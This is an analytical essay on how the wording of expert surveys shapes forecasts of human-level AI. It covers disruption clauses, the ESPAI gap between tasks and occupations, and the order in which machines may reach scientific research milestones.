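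The interviews are better evidence of how experts read such questions than of when AI will arrive. Rohrer called his numbers wild guesses and had read other people's replies before sending his own. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI* (2011), Franklin, a computer scientist, asked Kruel to warn readers that his responses were "strictly half-baked".

### What a condition is for

AI researchers know about algorithms and computing power, but they have no special knowledge of whether two countries will go to war. If a survey team asks them for a plain date, their answers mix forecasts about the technology with guesses about events like wars. One researcher might say 2060 because she thinks the technology will take that long. Another might also say 2060 because he thinks it will take until 2045 and adds fifteen years for a war he expects. If the team asked them to assume no wars,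 he would say 2045 and she would still say 2060, and readers could see that they disagree about the technology.

Forecasters sometimes add a condition unprompted. At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and one of Kruel's interviewees, posted a forecast for human-level AI with a mean of 2028. He assumed that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war".

The drawback is that the answer is no longer a plain forecast, which matters more for later dates because the condition has to hold for longer. A respondent who gives 10% by 2027 and 90% by 2100 is assuming that the condition holds for only a few years in her first answer, but for most of a century in her last. Her early dates may therefore be close to what she expects, while the later ones could be far too optimistic.

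The disruption clause is also one-sided, because it rules out only "negative" disruptions. Respondents should still allow for good luck, such as an unexpected breakthrough or a government that multiplies research funding by ten. Excluding most bad luck but not good luck will produce earlier dates than a plain forecast would.

### Five events

The table applies the clauses to particular events, where their differences are clearest. "Allowed" means the event is compatible with the condition, so respondents should let it affect their dates. "Ruled out" means they should answer as if the event could not happen.

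| Event | "no global catastrophe halts progress" | Disruption clause | "beneficial political and economic development" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | Allowed | Unclear | Probably ruled out |
| A war that cuts off advanced chips for three years | Unclear | Unclear | Ruled out |
| A law that forbids training larger models for five years | Allowed | Unclear | Depends on the respondent's politics |
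| A leading laboratory shelves a model it considers unsafe | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI system causes mass deaths, and governments shut down AI research | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Covid-19 was a global catastrophe, but it did not halt progress in AI, so it did not violate Sandberg and Bostrom's clause. ESPAI's disruption clause is harder to apply. In 2020, biologists lost access to their laboratories for months, while AI researchers, who mostly need computers and an internet connection, kept working. The pandemic arguably broke the condition if "human scientific activity" means science as a whole, but the condition still held if the phrase means the activity that leads to HLMI. Anyone scoring the forecasts from the first ESPAI survey, in 2016, has to choose between these readings.

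The chip war raises a similar problem. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a blockade could stop deliveries while universities stayed open. Strictly speaking, this would disrupt manufacturing rather than scientific activity, though few respondents would read the clause so narrowly. If a government moved physicists and biologists into a crash programme to build military AI, a war might even bring the milestone forward while causing a major negative disruption to science as a whole.

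The word "beneficial" in Kruel's condition is weak because respondents can disagree about what qualifies. A respondent who thinks AI is dangerous might consider a well-enforced five-year legal pause beneficial, in which case she should allow for it in her date. Someone who thinks the same law would be a mistake should ignore it. The two could agree completely about the technology and the chance of a pause, yet give dates several years apart because they disagree about policy.

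It is also unclear whether the pause would meet the disruption clause's condition of a major disruption of human scientific activity. The pause would stop one line of research by law but would not restrict fields such as chemistry and astronomy. A respondent could reasonably count it as a major disruption because AI research is the science that matters here, or decide that it isn't one because most science would go on.

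If a laboratory decides not to release a model, all three conditions still hold. The model could count towards ESPAI's milestone but not towards LEAP's, which requires a system on sale.

Even the word "human" now causes difficulty. In 2012 it added little, since only humans did science. But if machines take over most research before they can do every other task, human scientific activity will shrink because AI is succeeding. Respondents who read the condition literally might ignore that future, which presumably no survey designer wants.

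All three clauses rule out the last event in the table, in which AI causes a catastrophe and governments end the research. Unlike an earthquake or a natural pandemic, this event is more likely if AI is advancing quickly. A respondent who ignores it must therefore also decide whether to change her opinion of the technology.

### Supposing a condition, or learning that it holds

A respondent can follow an instruction to assume something in two ways. She can suppose that the condition holds and leave all her other beliefs unchanged, as if someone had promised to prevent any disruption. Or she can imagine learning that no disruption occurred and consider what she could infer about the world from that.

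The readings can lead to quite different answers. Consider a respondent who thinks human-level AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If nothing disrupts research, she gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2045 in the easy case and a 20% chance in the hard case. She also thinks powerful AI may cause an accident that leads governments to stop the research. She puts the chance of this at 60% in the easy case, where AI improves fast, and 10% in the hard case.

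If she supposes that there is no disruption, the two cases remain equally likely, and her answer is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55.

If she treats it as news, she has to count only the futures that escape disruption. Of a hundred possible futures, fifty are easy, and twenty of those escape. Of the fifty hard ones, forty-five escape. AI arrives by 2045 in eighteen of the twenty easy futures and nine of the forty-five hard ones, so her answer is

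(18 + 9) / (20 + 45) = 27 / 65 ≈ 0.42.

The absence of a disaster has told her that AI was probably hard to build after all.

Treating a condition as evidence can also raise the probability a respondent gives. If she expects AI to be the main source of economic growth, learning that economic development went well suggests that AI progressed quickly. With Kruel's final wording, respondents would also have to consider whether development went well because governments restrained AI, which would suggest slower progress.

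Survey designers have not said which reading they want. The verb "assume" in the disruption clause seems to mean that respondents should suppose the condition, while Kruel's remark used the notation for conditional probability, which means treating the condition as news. A designer who wants to isolate the technical difficulty of AI should have respondents suppose the condition, but a planner who intends to combine the answer with the chance of a disruption needs them to treat it as news. The respondent above gives research a 65% chance of escaping disruption. Multiplying this by 55%, her answer when she supposes the condition, gives 36%, but AI arrives in an undisturbed world by 2045 in only 27 of her hundred futures.

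The choice between readings probably made little difference in the first Kruel interviews. Rohrer put the chance of extinction from badly designed AI below 1%, Finin put it at 0.001, and Hayes called the idea ludicrous. People who thought AI so harmless presumably did not expect it to cause catastrophes or bans, so they would have learned almost nothing about AI from hearing that none had occurred. The readings differ for respondents who think fast progress makes a disruption more likely.

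Müller and Bostrom's later questions could also be hard to answer, because respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". Respondents estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI and within thirty years, and the medians were 10% and 75%. But nearly 18% had answered an earlier question about promising research approaches by ticking "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Someone who believes that would have to give up much of what she thinks about intelligence if she learned that HLMI existed, and she has almost nothing to reason from when she is only asked to suppose it.

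Other studies clearly require the second reading. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey by METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of various events given hypothetical test results. In one question, they had to assume that by 2027 AI matches top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks, and give the probability of a rapid acceleration in progress. METR wanted to know how to interpret such results if they occurred, so forecasters should have drawn every conclusion they could from them, including that AI had improved very quickly since 2025.

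### Assuming that nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, found that its own members had been making different assumptions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up the AI. The median forecasts were November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

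*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits in an appendix that its team had never made clear whether their forecast dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. The team's supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but the team had not thought much about it, and some members had explicitly assumed that the dates did not. From then on, all the team's dates would be conditional on progress "going as fast as is technically feasible". The team considered this more informative than estimating the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown.

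Thousands of survey respondents answering separately can surely differ over this without noticing if three people who work together on forecasts can.

The wording changed again in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The team may have meant the new phrase as shorthand for the old one, but it rules out fewer events. If investors lost interest in AI, for example, progress would fall short of what is technically feasible, although nobody had chosen to slow it. A war that stopped chip deliveries would not normally be a deliberate slowdown either, so the November date should allow for that possibility.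 The phrase does rule out a five-year legal pause. One laboratory's decision to shelve a model would be deliberate, but hardly substantial if its rivals carried on. A shutdown in response to a catastrophe caused by AI would be deliberate even though the catastrophe was an accident.

The November post also gives a date that is conditional on new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the model of Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The team discarded every run of its model that did not match the 1.7 figure. In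 the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

Those runs differed from the rest in other ways too. In most of them, AI already had better judgement about research by September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because growth since May was then less steep than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure. The team could not have learned either of these things by assuming a speed-up of 1.7 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

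The no-slowdown condition seems to work differently. The authors apparently assumed there would be no slowdowns, without treating their absence as evidence about AI progress. If they had, the forecast might well have been later. They call a pause "incredibly urgent" if this level of AI is coming in 2027, so they should expect companies and governments to be most likely to act in the futures where AI advances fastest. A year in which nobody acted would be some evidence that progress had been slower, or at least had looked less alarming.

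### Why pauses now need a mention

When Kruel sent out his questions, survey designers had little reason to mention a legal pause. All three researchers in his first batch thought the danger from AI was small or non-existent, and Rohrer and Finin saw no need to spend more on reducing it. By late 2026, some forecasters were also campaigning to stop the AI they were forecasting. They included the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) were in a much better state.

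A pause also matters more when the forecast date is close. In 2016, ESPAI's median for HLMI was forty-five years away, with decades of uncertainty around it, so a two-year pause would have made little difference. If a forecast made in November 2026 gave a date in 2027, a two-year pause would more than double the wait.

An explicit condition also lets a forecast serve as a warning. If governments read "2027, unless someone slows it down" and then slow it down, the forecasters were not wrong. But the slowdown would make their forecast almost impossible to check, since nobody will know whether AI would otherwise have arrived in 2027. The condition is also easily lost. The full title of the November post continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with no mention of a slowdown.

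### A model clause

A clause that avoids most of these problems could read:

> Suppose that, from today until machines reach the milestone, no war, disaster, law or agreement sets AI research back by more than a year in total. Rule out such delays even if AI itself causes them. Do not change your view of how hard the technology is. Then answer again without these assumptions.

The words "suppose" and "do not change your view" instruct respondents not to treat the condition as new information, so their first answer reflects technical difficulty alone. The period ends when machines reach the milestone, because a later war would not affect the date.

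The list of events replaces the words "disruption" and "beneficial". Respondents assume that no law causes a long enough delay, so they don't have to decide whether a pause would be good for the world. Recessions and a single laboratory's decision to shelve a model are not on the list, so respondents should allow for them. Funding and caution affect every technology, and a date that excluded their effects would be a forecast for an unusually reckless and well-funded industry. A survey designer who disagrees can add recessions and shelved models to the list.

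"AI research" is narrower than "human scientific activity". A blockade of chip factories counts if it delays AI research, whether humans or machines do that research, but the closure of biology laboratories does not count. The one-year limit replaces "major" and "substantial". Nobody can measure exactly how far a law has set research back, because nobody knows what would have happened without it, but respondents will at least be picturing delays of similar size. The sentence about AI as a cause is needed because some respondents would otherwise consider a catastrophe caused by AI part of the technology's normal development.

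The second answer makes the questionnaire longer, which may reduce the number of replies. For this reason, Müller and Bostrom kept theirs to four main questions, and one LessWrong member advised Kruel to cut several of his. But the second answer gives readers the unconditional forecast directly, without a separate estimate of how likely the condition is. If a respondent answers 2045 with the assumptions and 2052 without them, she expects wars, disasters and politics to delay human-level AI by about seven years.

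## Asking about tasks or about occupations

The clearest evidence of how much wording matters comes from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Each round asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Those asked about occupations gave dates roughly 70 to 100 years later. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 round, which were still unpublished in October 2025. Its title continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so researchers' dates have apparently moved earlier again, but AI Impacts' short summary of the round names no years.

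### Two definitions and a random draw

HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues define full automation of labour (FAOL) in terms of occupations. An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". As with HLMI, they ask respondents to ignore any advantage of simply being human and to think of feasibility rather than adoption.

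AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. Randomly assigned groups this large should hold much the same mix of opinions, so a difference of decades has to come from the questions. Both groups also included people using each answer format, which rules out the format as the cause. Skipped questions can't explain the difference either, since Grace reports that an average of 96% of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it. The lowest figure was 90%, for a question about the occupation of AI researcher.

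| Round | Every task (HLMI), 10% | Every task (HLMI), 50% | Every occupation (FAOL), 10% | Every occupation (FAOL), 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 row has two dates for occupations because Grace and colleagues' paper on the later surveys gives 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. The discrepancy probably comes from their original report on the 2016 survey, which gives the wait as 120 years in the abstract and 122 in the main text. When they discuss the 2022 answers about occupations, they give only the 50% year.

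### Why the dates should be almost the same

If machines can do every task that a plumber does, including finding the fault and deciding what to do about it, they can presumably do a plumber's job. In the definition of FAOL, the word "task" is itself used for an occupation, in a phrase about machines that could be built "to carry out the task". In the 2016 report, Grace and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar" and listed them as different ways of asking for the same forecast.

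Respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though if anything FAOL should come first. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, but machines that could do every job might still fail at something nobody is paid to do. The probability of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI.

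Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, meaning a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. But in the same passage, they give HLMI Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which requires only most occupations. All occupations would naturally take longer than most of them, so readers could easily miss that the gap is puzzling.

The gap between task and occupation forecasts also appears within groups whose timelines differ widely. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in about 104, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in about 169.

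Respondents don't seem to have answered the occupations question carelessly either. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and interest in AI surged. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. Each fell by about a third, as if both groups were responding to the same news. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among respondents who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format and found that neither was likely to be due to chance. From 2016 to 2022, however, the two forecasts had moved in opposite directions. The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved more than 25 years later. Someone who followed only the occupations question would have concluded in 2022 that researchers had become much more pessimistic about AI.

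### The disruption clause

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question included the disruption clause, so respondents who gave dates for occupations were supposed to allow for wars and other disasters. This should make the dates for occupations later, which is consistent with the survey results.

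The clause is unlikely to account for a seventy-year gap, though, because respondents would have to think severe disruption extremely likely. It explains the early part of the forecasts even less well. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within four years and FAOL a 10% chance within fourteen. Few of them can have expected a disaster soon enough to explain the extra ten years.

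Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey provides a rough check. Its main sample gave 2060 for tasks without any disruption clause, almost the same date as the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI respondents gave with the clause. Zhang's milestone was easier, which could have hidden a modest effect of omitting the clause but is unlikely to have hidden an effect of seventy years.

### The questions that came first

The other difference is that people in the occupations group answered questions about particular occupations before the question about FAOL. They first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for that too.

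The last-occupation question could have a large effect on answers about FAOL. Suppose a respondent names nursery teachers and gives a 50% chance that their work will be automatable by 2110. Occupations can't all be automatable before nursery teaching is, so she can't consistently give a 50% date for FAOL earlier than 2110. Someone in the HLMI group might hold the same opinion about nursery teachers but never have reason to think about them.

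Three of the four listed occupations probably did little to make the dates later. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053, all before the HLMI date of 2061. The exception is AI research, which they expected to take far longer to automate.

AI Impacts has published anonymised responses, so an analyst could check how many people gave the same years for FAOL as for their last occupation. If hardly anyone did, the last-occupation question would be a poor explanation. Many matches would be harder to interpret, because a consistent respondent might give the same years even without being asked to name an occupation first.

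### What people picture

A third possible explanation, which Grace and colleagues do not raise, is that thinking of particular jobs brings obstacles to mind. "Every task" is abstract, and an AI researcher may imagine one very capable system that can do anything. She is more likely to read "every occupation" and think of roofers, midwives and bomb-disposal officers, whose jobs each have some feature that would be difficult for a machine. This could happen even if the FAOL question came first in the survey.

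A list of separate obstacles also lowers the probability that all of them will be overcome. Suppose she thinks that each of the five hardest occupations has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2080. If she treats them as five unrelated problems, the chance that machines can do all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If she thinks one general advance would solve all five together, the chance is still 90%. Both answers follow from the same opinion about each job, and the wording of the question may determine which way she thinks about the jobs.

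On this account, the occupations group may have taken the word "all" more literally, while the HLMI group was answering a looser question about very capable AI. Some other answers in the survey fit this. In 2023, respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the 10% makes no sense, because a machine built so differently from a person would not beat people at everything by only a small margin. His criticism is fair if respondents had the literal definition in mind, but a long delay would be reasonable if they were picturing a machine that could not yet do many jobs. These answers are only suggestive, because "vastly better" is a high standard that could also explain the delay.

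Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated those rates of progress, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years, closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covered a single research area, such as vision, so it doesn't show when machines will be able to do a midwife's whole job.

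### Jobs as more than their tasks

Respondents may also believe that an occupation involves more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues mention that participants may think tasks and occupations are less closely connected than the definitions suggest. In a hospital, for example, thirty machines might each do one part of a nurse's work better and more cheaply than she can. Somebody would still have to notice that a patient has become confused, decide which of the thirty jobs can wait, and answer to the family if something goes wrong. A respondent might say that the machines can do all of the nurse's tasks but not her job.

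This view of work, though natural, is hard to reconcile with HLMI as defined, because noticing, deciding and designing a system in which thirty machines work together are tasks too. Answering to the family may be different if people insist that a human do it, but both definitions exclude the advantage of being human. Perhaps respondents found that advantage harder to disregard when thinking about a nurse or a priest than about tasks in general.

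Respondents may also have had trouble with the instruction to ignore adoption. The 2016 report describes the occupations question as emphasising consequences for employment. A respondent who reads "full automation of labour" could easily think about unions, licensing laws and customers who prefer a person, and give the year in which she expects jobs to disappear.

These explanations need not shift every respondent by seventy years to produce the gap. The published dates come from averaging all the respondents' probability curves, and the date at which the average reaches 50% depends heavily on how many people think the milestone is almost out of reach. Suppose that 20% of the HLMI group see practically no chance of it before 2150. The average then reaches 50% when the other respondents average about 63%. If 45% of the FAOL group are equally sceptical, the others must average about 91%, which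 could take many decades more. The 10% date is affected much less, since the others need to average only about 13% in the HLMI group and 18% in the FAOL group. This may partly explain why the 2023 forecasts are ten years apart at 10% but 69 years apart at 50%.

### Four versions of one question

A survey team could separate most of these causes by giving four random groups the same definition of FAOL. Two groups would receive the disruption clause and two would not. Within each pair, one group would first answer the questions about particular occupations, including the one they expect to be automated last, and the other would go straight to FAOL. A fifth group would answer the existing HLMI question in the same survey, because researchers' expectations change too fast to compare FAOL answers with HLMI answers from an earlier year.

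The table shows the 50% dates that would result if a single cause produced the whole gap, using the 2023 dates for illustration.

| Version of the FAOL question | The clause is the cause | The earlier questions are the cause | The idea of an occupation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause, particular occupations first (ESPAI's version) | 2116 | 2116 | 2116 |
| Clause, particular occupations first | 2047 | 2116 | 2116 |
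| No clause, straight to FAOL | 2116 | 2047 | 2116 |
| Clause, straight to FAOL | 2047 | 2047 | 2116 |

Real results would probably fall between these. If adding the clause brought the date forward by ten years and removing the earlier questions brought it forward by thirty, the definition itself would account for the remaining years, nearly thirty. The two changes might also affect each other. People who have just given 2110 as the date for the last occupation have more years in which to imagine wars, so the clause could matter more to them than to others.

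The last column covers both respondents who think of obstacles and those who believe that a job is more than its tasks. To tell them apart, the team could ask a sixth group about particular occupations before asking the HLMI question. If the HLMI date then moved towards 2116, thinking about real jobs would be enough to make people more cautious, whatever they believed about how jobs relate to tasks. If it hardly moved, respondents probably see a difference between jobs and their tasks. The team could also ask people directly, at the end, whether machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation. Grace says that AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people talk through their thinking as they answer. This would be a good way to find out whether "all occupations" makes them think of obstacles, such as unions, or of jobs that seem to be more than their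 tasks, such as midwifery.

ESPAI is large enough for this experiment. The 2,488 people who answered one of the two questions in 2023 would make five groups of nearly 500 each, or six of a little over 400. That should be more than enough to detect an effect of several decades, though perhaps not one of five years. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged so that it can compare rounds, and it could still do so because two of the groups would receive the existing wording.

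### Using two dates seventy years apart

Many accounts of ESPAI give only the date for tasks. Grace (2022) did so when she announced the preliminary 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* She gave 37 years for HLMI but said that leaving out the occupations answers biased the figure, since those answers had been strikingly later in 2016. When the 2023 results appeared, AI Impacts said that the two questions had "as always" received very different answers. The abstract of the full paper gives both dates, and anyone who cites the survey should do the same.

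Adamczewski pooled the answers to the two questions and recommends reporting a range instead of one median year. His range runs from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. He must have combined the answers differently from Grace and colleagues, since an equal mixture of their two curves would have passed 25% by 2047. Still, his 55-year range reflects what the respondents said more fairly than either 2047 or 2116 does. The midpoint of those two years, about 2081, is not a good solution, because neither group gave that date and a single year would hide their disagreement.

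A range doesn't remove the contradiction, however. Disruptions aside, a reader who trusts the 2047 date for every task should expect every occupation to be automatable by about then, and a reader who trusts the 2116 date for occupations should not expect machines to do every task any earlier. Neither date is a forecast of what employers will do, so it would be a mistake to conclude that machines will be able to do every task in 2047 but people will keep their jobs until 2116 because employers are slow to change.

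The HLMI date of 2047 may be too early for the milestone as written, if many respondents were thinking of something less than every task. The FAOL date of 2116 may be too late, if the earlier questions led respondents to focus on the job hardest to automate. Until an experiment tests this, 2047 is best read as researchers' answer about very capable general AI, and 2116 as their answer after looking for jobs that might resist automation.

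The early dates are more useful because they depend less on the wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. A government that wants to be ready for a one-in-ten chance therefore has to choose between dates ten years apart, both less than fifteen years after the survey.

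## Asking about scientific and technical work separately

A single date for human-level AI doesn't show which abilities machines will gain first, and that order could change the date. The earlier machines learn to do AI research, the more they could speed up progress on the abilities they still lack. Kruel defined human-level AI entirely by skill at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. ESPAI and the 2009 survey of AGI specialists instead asked for separate dates for scientific work and other milestones, and the combined answers in both surveys put research late.

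### The order in the 2009 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as PhD students, and one was a software patent attorney. Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing "Nobel-quality scientific work", and achieving superhuman intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they gave a best guess for each milestone, along with years for several lower and higher probabilities. They did this once assuming existing funding and once assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year.

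With existing funding, the median dates were 2030 for the third-grade milestone, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The five-year gap between the last two is short if machines develop as people do, since nearly everyone learns to hold a conversation but hardly anyone does Nobel-quality research. Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone.

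The medians also suggest more agreement than there was. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report in *How long until human-level AI?* that the experts strongly disagreed about both the order and the timing of the milestones. Medians can even put milestones in an order that most respondents reject. For example, three people might date the Turing test and Nobel-quality science as follows:

| | Turing test | Nobel-quality science |
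|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2040 | 2030 |
| Second respondent | 2060 | 2045 |
| Third respondent | 2030 | 2080 |
| Median | 2040 | 2045 |

These are the survey's own medians, but two of the three people expect the science first.

Some respondents argued that machines would reach the science milestone before passing the Turing test. One told Goertzel and colleagues that the Turing test was harder because a machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass as a person. Another thought both would require the same kinds of intelligence, but that the test would also require a machine to fake human irrationality and emotion. A similar comment was that human minds get bored, wander and think about sex, and that nobody has much reason to reproduce these habits in a computer because they don't help with science. By contrast, one expert thought the third-grade milestone might come first,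 because better language processing might be enough to pass the exam without giving a machine the intelligence of a child.

Part of the disagreement may have come from participants having different versions of the Turing test in mind. Some asked which version to consider, and the survey team told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by trickery. Those who didn't ask could have been giving dates for the easier, five-minute version.

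The enormous budget moved the dates by only a few years. A typing error showed some respondents a figure of $1 billion, but the reasons they gave suggest that the correct figure would not have mattered much. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and several feared that huge sums would draw scholars into fundraising and administration. If a shortage of good ideas was holding the field back, machines that could do Nobel-quality science would have supplied them, and superhuman AI should have followed soon after.

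### ESPAI's research milestones

Grace and colleagues wrote much more specific questions. The table shows how they described the main research milestones in 2023, with a few others for comparison. The years are when the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

| Milestone | What machines must do | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Bestselling fiction | Write a novel or story "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | About 2030 |
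| Replicating a machine-learning paper | Take a study from a leading conference and "replicate the study without more input from humans", to the standards of an existing reproducibility contest | 2035 |
| House wiring | "Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home" | 2040 |
| Writing a machine-learning paper | Start from a one-sentence question, carry out a study and describe it in a paper good enough for "a leading machine learning conference" | 2042 |
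| Publishable theorems | "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" that today's top journals would publish, and think of the theorems too | 2045 |
| HLMI | Do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2047 |
| Long-unsolved problem | Take a list of famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans" | 2050 |
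| AI researcher | Do the whole occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Between 2050 and 2116 |

The last row gives a range because it is inferred from the order in which Grace and colleagues rank their milestones. Of these four, the unsolved problem comes earliest, then surgery, then AI research, then the full automation of labour in 2116. The date for AI research was nevertheless a quarter of a century earlier than in 2022, as AI Impacts noted when it announced the results.

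Respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. Five of the other six are in science and mathematics: the four research tasks in the table, and working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it. The sixth is wiring a house. Respondents expected a machine to be able to write a bestseller about fifteen years before one could produce publishable theorems. They also expected machines to fold laundry like a shop assistant, and two-legged robots to beat the fastest humans in a five-kilometre street race, before a machine could replicate a machine-learning paper.

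Respondents gave earlier dates for other technical work. Writing simple, readable Python code came first among all the ranked milestones, just ahead of writing a good high-school history essay. Respondents gave machines at least an even chance of building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model by 2028. They also expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, within ten years. In each of these tasks, somebody else has specified the job or already knows the answer, whereas the tasks with late dates require the machine to find out something new or, for replication, to repeat the work of people who did.

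The mathematics questions show the same division. Respondents expected machines to solve Putnam problems, which have known solutions, at least twelve years before proving publishable theorems. They expected a single famous unsolved problem to take another five years. The last two could easily have come in the opposite order, because the theorem question requires a machine to choose its own theorems and succeed routinely, while the famous problem requires only one success. Respondents apparently thought the famous problem was hard enough to take longer anyway, though progress in mathematics has since been much faster than they expected.

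The machine-learning questions also set different conditions. For the question about writing a paper, a machine has to produce only one acceptable paper, at any cost, whereas automating the occupation of AI researcher requires machines to do everything a researcher does, including choosing what to study, better and for less money. A gap of eight years or more between the two dates is therefore reasonable.

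### Parts that arrive after the whole

The dates for the unsolved problem, the surgeon and the AI researcher are harder to make sense of, because all three come after the date for HLMI. HLMI covers the tasks that make up an AI researcher's work.

Probabilities must follow the same rule. In every future in which machines can do everything by 2047, they can also do AI research by 2047, and there may be other futures in which they can do AI research but not everything. For any year, then,

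probability of the whole ≤ probability of each part.

If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, the automation of AI research must have at least a 50% chance of happening by then.

The unsolved problem is a less clear case. HLMI compares machines with human workers, and no human worker has solved the problems on the list. Machines could therefore be slightly better than every living mathematician and still fail to solve them for a few years. But such machines would also be cheaper than mathematicians, so a laboratory could run thousands of them at once. A three-year delay is possible on this reading, although it seems unlikely that respondents reasoned this way.

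Averaging alone can't have created the contradiction. If each person gives the part at least as high a probability as the whole, the average for the part will also be at least as high. The contradiction must come from people who contradict themselves, differences between the groups who answered, or the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers.

Different groups answered these questions, with about 250 people dating each task and 1,714 dating HLMI. Individual answers varied so widely that chance alone could move the date for one task by three years, which is the whole gap between the dates for the unsolved problem and HLMI. Chance is a less likely explanation for AI research, because everyone in the occupations group (774 people in 2023) received that question.

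AI Impacts put each respondent in either the tasks group or the occupations group, so no one could give contradictory dates for AI research and HLMI. The occupations group gave much later dates for human-level performance as a whole, and whatever made them more cautious probably affected their dates for surgeons and AI researchers too. Their questions also lacked the disruption clause.

Roughly 140 people would have dated both HLMI and the unsolved problem, and so could have contradicted themselves. The survey had 39 tasks with about 250 answers each, and each person dated four tasks, so roughly 2,440 people must have dated tasks. Only 2,778 people took part, so at least 1,370 or so of those who dated HLMI also dated four tasks, and about one in ten of them would have received the unsolved problem. The published answers would show how many put the problem after HLMI. If few did, the contradiction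 is mostly an accident of sampling, but if half did, many respondents did not take "every task" to include mathematics.

The answer formats are a smaller complication. People who gave probabilities for fixed years produced later dates than those who gave years for fixed probabilities, but both kinds of answer went into every milestone. However, Adamczewski points out that the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead in the HLMI question, but 10, 20 and 50 in the one about all occupations. He also found that the fitted curves sometimes miss one of a respondent's three points badly. Either problem could shift a date a little, even if every respondent were consistent.

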